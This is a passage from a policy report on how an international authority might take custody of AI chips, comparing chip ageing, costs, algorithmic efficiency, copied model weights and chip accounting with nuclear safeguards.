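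An exclusive right to buy finished AI chips would be a narrower power for an international authority than owning the factories. Companies would keep their factories and go on making phone processors, while inspectors checked that every AI chip went to the authority. The Euratom treaty contains a milder version of this right, an option to buy nuclear material produced in member states. The authority would still need a say over new factories and the machines that equip them, because a factory outside the agreement would not have to sell it any chips.

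## Chips lose their value within years

An international owner could store uranium or plutonium for decades with almost no change in the material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years, so a stock loses about 0.14% in fifty years. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. An AI chip stored for ten years would probably still work, but on current trends a new one would do the same job for less than a tenth of the price.

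Since 2019 the IAEA has owned a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. It is stored in steel cylinders at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan, and a country can apply to buy some if its usual supplier cuts it off. Donors gave $150 million to cover the purchase and about 20 years of operation. The cylinders need guards and periodic checks, but the uranium doesn't need to be replaced. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so the same money would buy about 3,750 of them. The IAEA would have to replace those chips every few years to keep the reserve useful.

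People who argue about how long a chip lasts often mean different things. A chip can break, or it can keep working but become a poor use of electricity compared with newer models. Its owner's accountants also write down its value on a schedule that may not match either of these.

### How often chips break

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty processors caused 148 of them and faulty memory another 72, according to Data Center Dynamics. At that rate, these two kinds of fault would affect about 9% of the chips in a year. The share that fails permanently is probably lower, because engineers can fix some faults by restarting or repairing the machine.

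Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate of a single H100 at about one per 50,000 hours (5.7 years). Dividing the Llama run's 21 million chip-hours by all 419 interruptions gives almost the same number, so Epoch's figure seems to include bad cables and switches as well as bad chips.

Older machines have a longer record of failures. Researchers closely studied those in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that more than 95% of the best-cooled third of Titan's graphics processors survived three years. After six years, more than 90% survived in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest. These six-year rates imply losses of roughly 2 to 8% a year. Modern chips draw more power and may wear out faster, but Google says it still runs eight-year-old chips at full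 load.

Goedecke also traced the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" to an anonymous Google employee, who apparently made it in a paid interview. An anonymous investor then posted the employee's words online. The claim may be true of some badly cooled data centres, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence from Titan.

### Newer chips and the rent of old ones

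Most chips will become outdated before they break. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so after four years a buyer gets nearly three times as much computing for the same money. Chips are used for the largest training runs for only a few years. Epoch AI measured the time between a chip's release and the last publication of a top-ten model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5, though only five modern chip designs had a long enough history to include.

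A limited electricity supply can shorten a chip's useful life further. If a data centre can't get more power, every old chip uses electricity that a newer one could turn into more computation. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that a working H100 could become worth almost nothing once newer chips are efficient enough by comparison. The Titan supercomputer's operators closed it for a similar reason, preferring to spend their money and effort on a faster successor.

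Rental prices, however, rose in 2026. The rent for an H100, a chip released in 2022, rose 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour in September, according to the South Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Nvidia's newer B200 cost $6.75 an hour but performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second, so customers were paying slightly more per unit of computing for the old chip. These prices are volatile and depend on who measures them. In mid-October, H100 transactions averaged $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

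Older chips still find customers. The cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for Nvidia A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The most likely reason is a shortage of compute. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI models' output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Open-weight models also give older chips useful work, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, because they can complete a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs.

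The evidence is consistent if buying a chip and running one are separate decisions. Fortune (2026) describes an asset as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. That is the right test for a buyer. An owner will keep running a chip as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost, unless they need the space or power for a better one. A chip can therefore stop being worth buying after three years and still be worth running after eight.

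### The dispute over useful lives

A company that buys a $40,000 chip and expects it to last four years reports a cost of $10,000 a year. If it assumes eight years instead, the yearly cost halves and its reported profits rise, even though the chip is the same (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). This effect on profits is why investors care so much about the assumption.

Large technology companies lengthened their estimates of their servers' useful lives between 2020 and 2024. Oracle, for example, raised its estimate from five years to six, according to Behind the Balance Sheet. In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers to five years because AI was advancing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

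Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks these lives are far too long and that two to three years is realistic. He estimates that the big companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because that is how long they see the chips last. The rents of 2026 support Nvidia's view, but a glut of chips could push rents down as fast as the shortage raised them. Rajgopal adds that a chip can keep working without ever earning back what it cost.

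The dispute affects what an international owner would have to pay. A government that compensated companies at book value (cost minus the depreciation charged so far) would pay much less under Burry's schedule.

### The share left to an owner who stops buying

If an authority bought every AI chip once and then stopped, its share would depend on how fast its own chips retired as well as on how many others bought. The world's stock grows by a factor *g* each year, so after *t* years it is *g*^*t* times its original size. A fraction *d* of the authority's chips retires each year, which leaves (1 − *d*)^*t* of them. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the authority's share:

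share after *t* years = ((1 − *d*) / *g*)^*t*

Epoch AI's latest estimate of *g* is 2.6, though it may fall. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson earlier estimated, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that the total stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI gives chips a typical lifespan of three to six years, so between a sixth and a third of them retire each year. A five-year lifespan gives a *d* of 0.2.

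| Assumption | *g* | *d* | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth, no chip ever retires | 2.6 | 0 | 38% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Current growth, five-year life | 2.6 | 0.2 | 31% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Faster growth, three-year life | 3.3 | 0.33 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Growth slows to 30% a year, five-year life | 1.3 | 0.2 | 62% | 23% | 9% |
| Others only replace what retires, five-year life | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 51% | 33% |

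At current growth rates, the age of the authority's chips matters much less than how many new chips are made. Even if the authority's chips lasted forever, its share of compute would fall below 6% in three years. Whether chips last three years or six matters a great deal to investors, but it hardly changes the authority's position until growth slows.

The formula assumes that chips retire at a constant rate, but few fail or go out of use when new and many do so around the same age, so the authority would lose less at first and more later. The value of 2.6 for *g* also counts only arithmetic speed. If *g* is instead 4.6, the growth in capacity to run AI agents, the authority's share with a five-year chip life would be 17% after one year and about 0.5% after three.

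### What the world's chips would cost

A fair price is hard to define because the usual ways of valuing a chip give different answers. Rajgopal distinguishes what a company paid, what the chip earns inside the business, what a buyer would pay for it now, and what it would cost to buy the same capability new. For a three-year-old H100 that cost $40,000, some of the relevant figures are:

| Figure | Amount |
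|---|---|
| Book value, assuming a six-year life | $20,000 |
| Book value, assuming a three-year life | Nothing |
| New hardware with the same capacity, after three years of 30% improvement | About $18,000 |
| One year's rent at $2.74 an hour | $24,000 before electricity and other costs |

An owner who expects two more years of rent like this would probably refuse $20,000, and courts in many countries would have to consider what a willing buyer would pay.

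Any estimate for the whole stock is rough. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. If about 30 million H100-equivalents joined the stock that year, each cost around $33,000, including its share of the building, power and cooling. Replacing the roughly 50 million in existence at that price would cost $1.7 trillion. Earlier capacity was more expensive. According to Epoch AI, the Amazon data centre that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 each. At that price, the world's stock would cost $2.5 trillion. Goedecke puts servers at 50 to 70% of a data centre's cost, so an authority that bought the servers and left the buildings to their owners might pay between $0.9 trillion and $1.8 trillion.

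To still own every chip a year later, the authority would have to replace the chips that retire and buy all the additional ones, which comes to *g* − (1 − *d*) times the existing stock. With a *g* of 2.6 and a *d* of 0.2, that is 1.8 times 50 million, or 90 million H100-equivalents. If hardware becomes 30% more cost-effective, they would cost about $2.3 trillion. Extending the recent 70% yearly growth in spending instead gives $1.7 trillion for 2027. By either method, keeping pace for one year costs about as much as buying the original stock. For comparison, the world's governments spent around $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, and the IAEA's regular budget is less than €500 million a year.

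An authority that held only a tenth of the world's compute would need a tenth of these sums, roughly $200 billion a year. Spending growth may also slow without a treaty. Epoch AI doubts that spending can keep rising at this rate unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

An authority that leased its chips at market rents could recover much of their cost, as cloud companies hope to. It would recover little if it kept them idle for safety or lent them cheaply to poorer countries. This is a disadvantage compared with uranium, because chips lose value even while idle, whereas an owner can withhold uranium for twenty years and still sell it.

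### Europe's jointly owned supercomputers

Governments already own advanced computers jointly. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) brings together the European Union, most European states and some private partners. It has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. It owns the most powerful machines itself and shares ownership of some smaller ones with the countries or organisations that host them. Researchers across Europe apply for computing time.

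EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, each roughly as capable as an H100. Buying and running it costs around €500 million, of which EuroHPC pays half and German governments pay the rest. Joint ownership has caused few difficulties, partly because each side gets computing time in proportion to what it paid.

EuroHPC's rules also cover ageing machines. Five years after one of its top machines passes its acceptance test, EuroHPC may transfer it to the host, sell it or scrap it. A host that takes over the machine pays its remaining value. In practice, planning for a successor starts earlier. Finland's LUMI opened in 2022, and in December 2024 EuroHPC chose Finland to host a new machine designed for AI.

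EuroHPC is therefore good evidence that states can share title to computers, agree on who uses them and replace them on schedule, but much weaker evidence that a world monopoly could work. JUPITER has about 0.05% of the world's AI compute. Even if EuroHPC spent its entire budget of about €1 billion a year on chips and data centres, it could buy roughly a thousandth of what the world added in 2026. Its members also gave up nothing to join, and their companies may buy as many chips as they like.

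Paying for replacements could become harder in a larger scheme. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, counts EuroHPC among the existing pools of public compute and applies the economist Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that rules about what members may take have to fit rules about what they contribute. States could pay for jointly owned uranium once, even if they then argued about its use for decades, but jointly owned chips would require them to agree on a new contribution every year. Any large member could then weaken the authority just by paying late.

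### Chips that escape control age too

Rapid ageing also helps a custodian. An authority could leave existing chips alone and take control only of new ones, through the factories or an exclusive right to buy their output. With a *g* of 2.6 and a *d* of 0.2, it would control 69% of the world's compute after one year, 91% after two and 97% after three. It would also avoid paying around $2 trillion for the existing stock. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

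Controlling new production would not be enough for fissile material. An authority that took over every enrichment plant today would still have to find the highly enriched uranium that countries made during the Cold War, because uranium enriched in 1960 can still be used in a bomb. Unlike a mistake in a register of chips, which matters less each year, a mistake in an old nuclear inventory stays dangerous indefinitely.

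Suppose a government hides 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world's stock, on the day an agreement begins. If a fifth of them retire each year, it has 256,000 left after three years. Those would be about 0.03% of the world total if the rest of the stock has kept growing at the current rate. The government can't openly return broken chips to the manufacturer, so it has to take spare parts from the others. Old chips also use more electricity for the same work. By Goedecke's figures, Nvidia's B100 does about five times the work of an A100 for twice the power, so a secret site with old chips would need a bigger power supply and give off more heat than one doing the same work with new chips.

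The hidden stock has lost almost all of its weight relative to everyone else's compute. This is a strong advantage if the danger is that a cheat will overtake the others, but it is less reassuring if a fixed amount of compute is dangerous in itself, because the stock keeps half of its absolute capacity. The remaining 256,000 chips could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eleven days, and better algorithms may make a run of that size more capable every year.

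The size of this advantage depends on the custodian's policy. The hidden share shrinks quickly because the world keeps making chips. If the custodian capped production at the level needed to replace retiring chips, a hidden share of 1% would still be about 0.5% after three years. If it stopped production, declared and hidden chips would age together and the hidden share would stay at 1%. Limits on supply would also keep old chips valuable. Fortune (2025) reported that a black market was already easing China's chip shortage, and the high chip rents of 2026 suggest that owners would have good reason to hide old chips rather than scrap them.

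Chip ageing helps some current proposals more than others. Plan A lets the world's compute grow, so any chips it misses at the start would soon be a small part of the total. The 2025 draft agreement could cap production, so it can rely on ageing much less. The numbers also support Scher and colleagues' decision not to track only new chips. If all of today's 50 million H100-equivalents went untracked, 32 million would remain after two years, nearly twenty times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Ageing would also reduce the value of a data centre that a government seized from the authority, but most of the chips would still work throughout the year that the 1946 board wanted for a response.

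## Better algorithms and copied models reduce the need for chips

An authority that owned every AI chip in the world would control only one of the things that make a model capable. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so a few chips that escape control can do more each year. Once somebody has trained a model, anyone with a copy of its weights can skip the training.

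### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Researchers measure it by tracking how much training compute developers need to reach a fixed level of capability, such as a score on a test. If reaching that score took 10²⁵ FLOP last year and takes 10²⁴ this year, efficiency has risen tenfold. The measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

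The best-known estimate is that efficiency triples every year. Ho and colleagues reached it in 2024 by fitting a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the estimate's 95% interval as 1.5× to 64× a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

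Newer estimates that include some of the later refinement are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale, and its main method gives 6× a year. It also compares individual models directly, a method it calls quite unreliable. Those comparisons gave a median of about 10× but ranged from 2× to 400×.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the 2025 draft agreement. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a series of scores on an index of ten tests. For each score, it draws a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average.

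These lines rest on very few models. In the full version of the study, the rates for single scores run from 2× to almost 30,000× a year. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example from other data, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million times. One critic of the MIRI study argued that some early models had used far more compute than they needed, which made their successors look efficient. Removing two of these models lowered the weighted average to 44× and left the median at 16×, so the objection explains only part of the result. Later models may also do better on tests than in real work.

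MIRI expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Epoch AI's best guess is 10×, with an interval of 2× to 50×. Because the intervals overlap, the two disagree less than their central estimates suggest. Both intervals also include the old estimate of 3×.

MIRI's study measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability. Progress at the frontier may be slower than catch-up, because followers can learn from the leader's methods and even train on its model's answers. Catch-up is the relevant rate for an authority worried about a small hidden project that repeats today's most dangerous results.

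### Gains that appear only at large scale

Epoch AI notes a problem with its best guess that efficiency improves 10× a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two have fairly similar designs. Better data probably explains part of the gain, and some improvements may save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

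Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for other improvements still gave a total gain of less than 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

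They then trained both designs at increasing sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9× at one level of quality to 29× at a better one. Extrapolating to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of a large training run in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more as training runs grow. The extrapolation is the weak point because it assumes that a trend continues over a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP.

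*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. In training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, design and data improved efficiency by only 1.57× a year. Patel and Han think the designs would matter more in large runs and careful selection of data might matter less.

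If both studies are right, algorithmic progress helps someone with a single gaming computer much less than it helps a large developer. This would make small stocks of chips less worrying than the headline rates suggest, but only stocks that supply far less compute than 16 H100s can in a few years.

### AI systems that do research

Human researchers produced most of the past gains, and AI systems are taking over a growing share of their work. As one sign of this, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Faster coding removes one delay in this research, but it does not translate directly into more efficient training.

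In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which is roughly the situation a cap on chips would create. In his model, this requires two improvements together. AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or the tasks that only humans can do will hold up the rest. Each chip must also do more research, or the same chips will be spread more thinly over the newly automated tasks.

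Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return. A return above 1 on efficiency means that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the automated research that the same chips can do. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, though both could plausibly be below 1. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest, so the measurement problems described above account for much of the uncertainty.

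His model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and for training new models, which could be the tightest constraint under a cap. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago review that found the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. For similar reasons, Epoch AI's February 2026 review leans against runaway progress, but it still gives about a 15% chance that efficiency could rise 100,000-fold in one year once AI has automated AI research.

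An authority therefore cannot assume that a fixed stock of chips means a fixed level of capability. That assumption would be more reasonable if the authority also controlled the chips that researchers use for experiments.

### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality, and the performance effect is that everyone can train a better model with the same money.

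If training becomes ten times more efficient, a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP can train a model that used to need 10²⁶, while a rival with 10²⁷ FLOP can train one that would have needed 10²⁸. The smaller developer can build more capable models than before but is still a hundredfold behind its rival. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large developers to discover dangerous capabilities first and others to reach them later. In the meantime, the leaders could use their models for defence, for instance to repair software before weaker models can attack it. This approach may fail in biology, where attacking could be much easier than defending.

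The access effect creates a problem for a custodian, which the performance effect partly offsets. An authority with most of the world's chips could stay ahead of a hidden project indefinitely, as long as it kept training better models. The 2025 draft agreement would give up this advantage because it bans large training runs for everyone. Hidden projects would then gain on the authority's best models, which would no longer be improving, unless the agreement also stopped algorithmic progress.

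### Sixteen chips and 2,000 years

The draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. How much protection this limit gives depends on how long such a cluster would need to train a leading model:

time = FLOP ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

The largest known training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and training typically achieves around half of the peak or less. At half utilisation, the calculation is:

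5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,000 years

Someone with the same 16 chips would need algorithms about 400 times as efficient to train an equally capable model in under five years. If efficiency rises by a factor *g* each year, a 400-fold gain takes log 400 ÷ log *g* years.

A violator would finish soonest by waiting until the run would take 1 ÷ ln *g* years, which is 11 months if algorithms improve 3× a year. Starting as soon as the run would take five years is slower, because algorithms keep improving during the run. The last column shows how soon a violator who waits could finish.

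| Yearly gain | Whose estimate | Wait until the run takes under five years | Earliest finish, including the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Patel and Han, small runs | 13 years | 17 years |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues | 8 years | 11 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 5.4 years | 7.9 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 20× | MIRI, overall expectation | 2 years | 3.2 years |
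| 60× | MIRI, highest average | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters far more than any detail about the chips. If an H100 sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, as the draft agreement assumes, the time needed with today's algorithms falls from 2,000 years to 1,000. But if algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, the same change in chip speed brings the finish forward by less than eight months.

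The table probably overstates the danger, for two reasons. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, and training requires several times as much memory as the weights alone, so a violator would need a smaller model that was just as capable. Also, researchers achieved these rates while their compute was growing quickly, and a treaty would take much of that compute away.

Scale offers limited protection, because a patient violator would benefit from most of the improvements that depend on it. In five years, 16 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times the 2023 budget in the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues.

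### No critical mass for AI

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall at a comparable rate, because physics fixes the critical mass. Better bomb designs do reduce the amount, and critics want to divide the official significant quantity by about eight. But the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of eight in less than two years if it shrinks 3× a year, and in 11 months if it shrinks 10× a year.

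Even if algorithms stopped improving, an authority would not know how much compute to treat as dangerous. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous capabilities, so they set their proposed ban at 10²⁴ FLOP out of caution. A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more compute on each answer, and a limit on training compute does not cover this.

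Nuclear inspectors can aim to keep a state's material below the amount needed for one bomb. AI has no similar threshold between harmless and decisive because, as Kahn and Horowitz argue in AI Frontiers, its value rises continuously with its performance.

Kahn and Horowitz allow one exception, which is that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage over everyone else. That would be a threshold of sorts, though they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. Many supporters of strict chip controls expect such an advantage, so they disagree with Kahn and Horowitz about whether a threshold exists. Neither side can say how much compute it would take to cross it.

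### Copied weights

Someone who knows how to design a nuclear bomb still needs fissile material. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research showing that access to weapon designs has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb. They argue that released model weights have no obvious nuclear parallel, because the weights already contain the result of all the computation used in training. A person with moderate expertise can download a copy for the price of a hard drive and avoid the cost of training entirely.

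*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) puts the weights of the largest leading open models at about one terabyte. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. A terabyte of weights would just fit in the memory of the 16 H100s that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored. Training a leading model on those 16 chips would take 2,000 years, but their owner could start running a copied model the day they got the weights.

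A developer also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. An inspector can watch a plant dilute highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel and measure how much is left. But training a large model creates many copies on different machines, and developers save more copies during training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and suggests that governments keep watching any company that has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, even after the company claims to have deleted it.

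Companies already publish very capable models on purpose. Epoch AI found that, from January 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The lag is longer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the strongest open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

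GLM-5.3 is good enough to do damage. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the updates. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 used these fixes to work out attacks that required only one click from the victim. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Z.ai can't recall the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

The delay might not stay at four months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that it repeatedly grows when a leading company finds a new method and shrinks as others work out what that company did. The delay also depends on companies' willingness to publish, which changes often. An authority that controlled all large training runs could forbid developers to release the results, so custody of chips could help prevent future releases, but it can do very little about models that people already have.

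### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, they train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of text from Claude. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning ability.

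The benefits of distillation depend on the size of the new model. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into several smaller ones. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, which is probably not enough to close a tenfold gap in compute. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind, and learning to reason in many different settings still takes large amounts of trial and error.

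An AI company's customers can copy some of its model's ability by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation, whereas a power station's customers get no uranium with their electricity. To prevent distillation, a custodian would have to limit who may use the best models, or how much they may use them. Keeping its strongest models to itself would make the custodian safer from distillation, but it would then have fewer benefits to share with the countries that had given up their own chips.

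### Lowering the limits over time

The limits on chips could be tightened as algorithms improve, and the draft agreement allows for this. If efficiency triples each year, the limits would have to fall by a factor of three each year to keep the same capability out of reach. The limit of 16 chips would then fall to five after one year and to a single H100 after two and a half. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the limit would reach one chip in about 14 months.

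A low initial limit on training compute stays effective for longer as algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the monitored share of compute must either start large or grow as efficiency improves. The draft agreement's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest known runs of 2025. If efficiency improves 3× a year, it would take almost six years before a run of that size could produce a model as capable as those from the largest 2025 runs. At 10× a year, it would take less than three.

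Each reduction in the chip limit also brings more people under control. A limit of 16 chips affects almost no private individuals, but a limit of one would affect small companies and university departments, and the next reduction would affect owners of gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. The 1946 board supported an international monopoly only because it could be narrow, but a monopoly on AI compute would have to keep widening.

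### Restricting research

The alternative is to slow progress in algorithms. The draft agreement would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it unavoidable here. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady yearly gains. The Transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress by one estimate, and a completely new approach to AI might need very little compute.

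They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, because a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Barnett adds that a government could hardly recruit many top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not open their classified programmes to inspectors. If AI systems can do the research themselves, monitoring researchers will achieve much less.

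Limits on chips would probably support these rules. If the most valuable improvements appear only at large scale, researchers without large clusters will struggle to find them, and Gundlach and colleagues think restrictions on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. But improvements in data seem harder to slow this way. Patel and Han found their twelvefold gain in training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 can finish in less than six hours. No limit on chips would stop experiments of that size, though their results may not carry over to large models.

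Nuclear control can survive a leaked idea because anyone who reads it still needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium, whereas a published AI idea can directly reduce the number of chips everyone needs. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could still find and recover hidden chips with difficulty. An owner of the world's chips would therefore also need some power over what scientists may investigate and publish. The authority proposed by the 1946 board would have led nuclear research but left most other research free.

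### The chips needed to run a copied model

A stolen or downloaded model still needs chips to run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 850,000 H100-equivalents for inference, more than 50,000 times the capacity of a 16-chip cluster. A small group running a copy of the same model on such a cluster could not serve millions of customers, automate a large part of an economy or run an army of AI researchers. Custody of chips could therefore limit the dangers that depend on a great deal of AI work, even after a model had been copied.

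Limiting access to chips offers much less protection when a model can do serious harm with little computation. The attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, and someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only one good adviser. Barnett concludes that if a model this dangerous existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, and that it would be far cheaper never to train it.

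Running a model also gets cheaper. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given level of performance on tests has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms alone contributing a factor of about 3. If algorithms keep improving at that rate and the number of chips needed falls in proportion to cost, work that takes 1,000 chips today will fit on 16 in a little under four years.

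## Counting and locating chips compared with nuclear material

Any limit on chips requires knowing how many exist and where they are. The IAEA has kept such accounts of nuclear material since the 1960s. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, because each chip is a whole object with a serial number, while plutonium often passes through a plant as a liquid or a powder. But a missing chip is harder to find than missing plutonium, because it emits no radiation and leaves no trace where it has been.

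### How the IAEA accounts for uranium and plutonium

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. The two sides divide the plant into zones and agree where the operator will measure whatever enters or leaves. After that, the work runs in a cycle of about a year:

1. The operator records every batch that arrives, leaves or changes form, and the government reports these changes to the IAEA.
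2. At the end of the cycle the operator takes stock. Staff count fuel assemblies, weigh and analyse powders, and measure the volume and concentration of liquids in tanks.
3. The operator compares the stock with the books and calculates the "material unaccounted for".
4. Inspectors check the books and repeat some of the measurements on randomly chosen items. They use radiation detectors on the spot and send small samples to the IAEA's laboratories near Vienna.
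5. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened or moved a container.

The calculation in the third step is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The amount of plutonium measured at a plant almost never exactly matches the amount in its records. Some plutonium sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, and every instrument reads slightly high or low. A large discrepancy may therefore be due to theft, plutonium left in the pipes or a badly calibrated scale.

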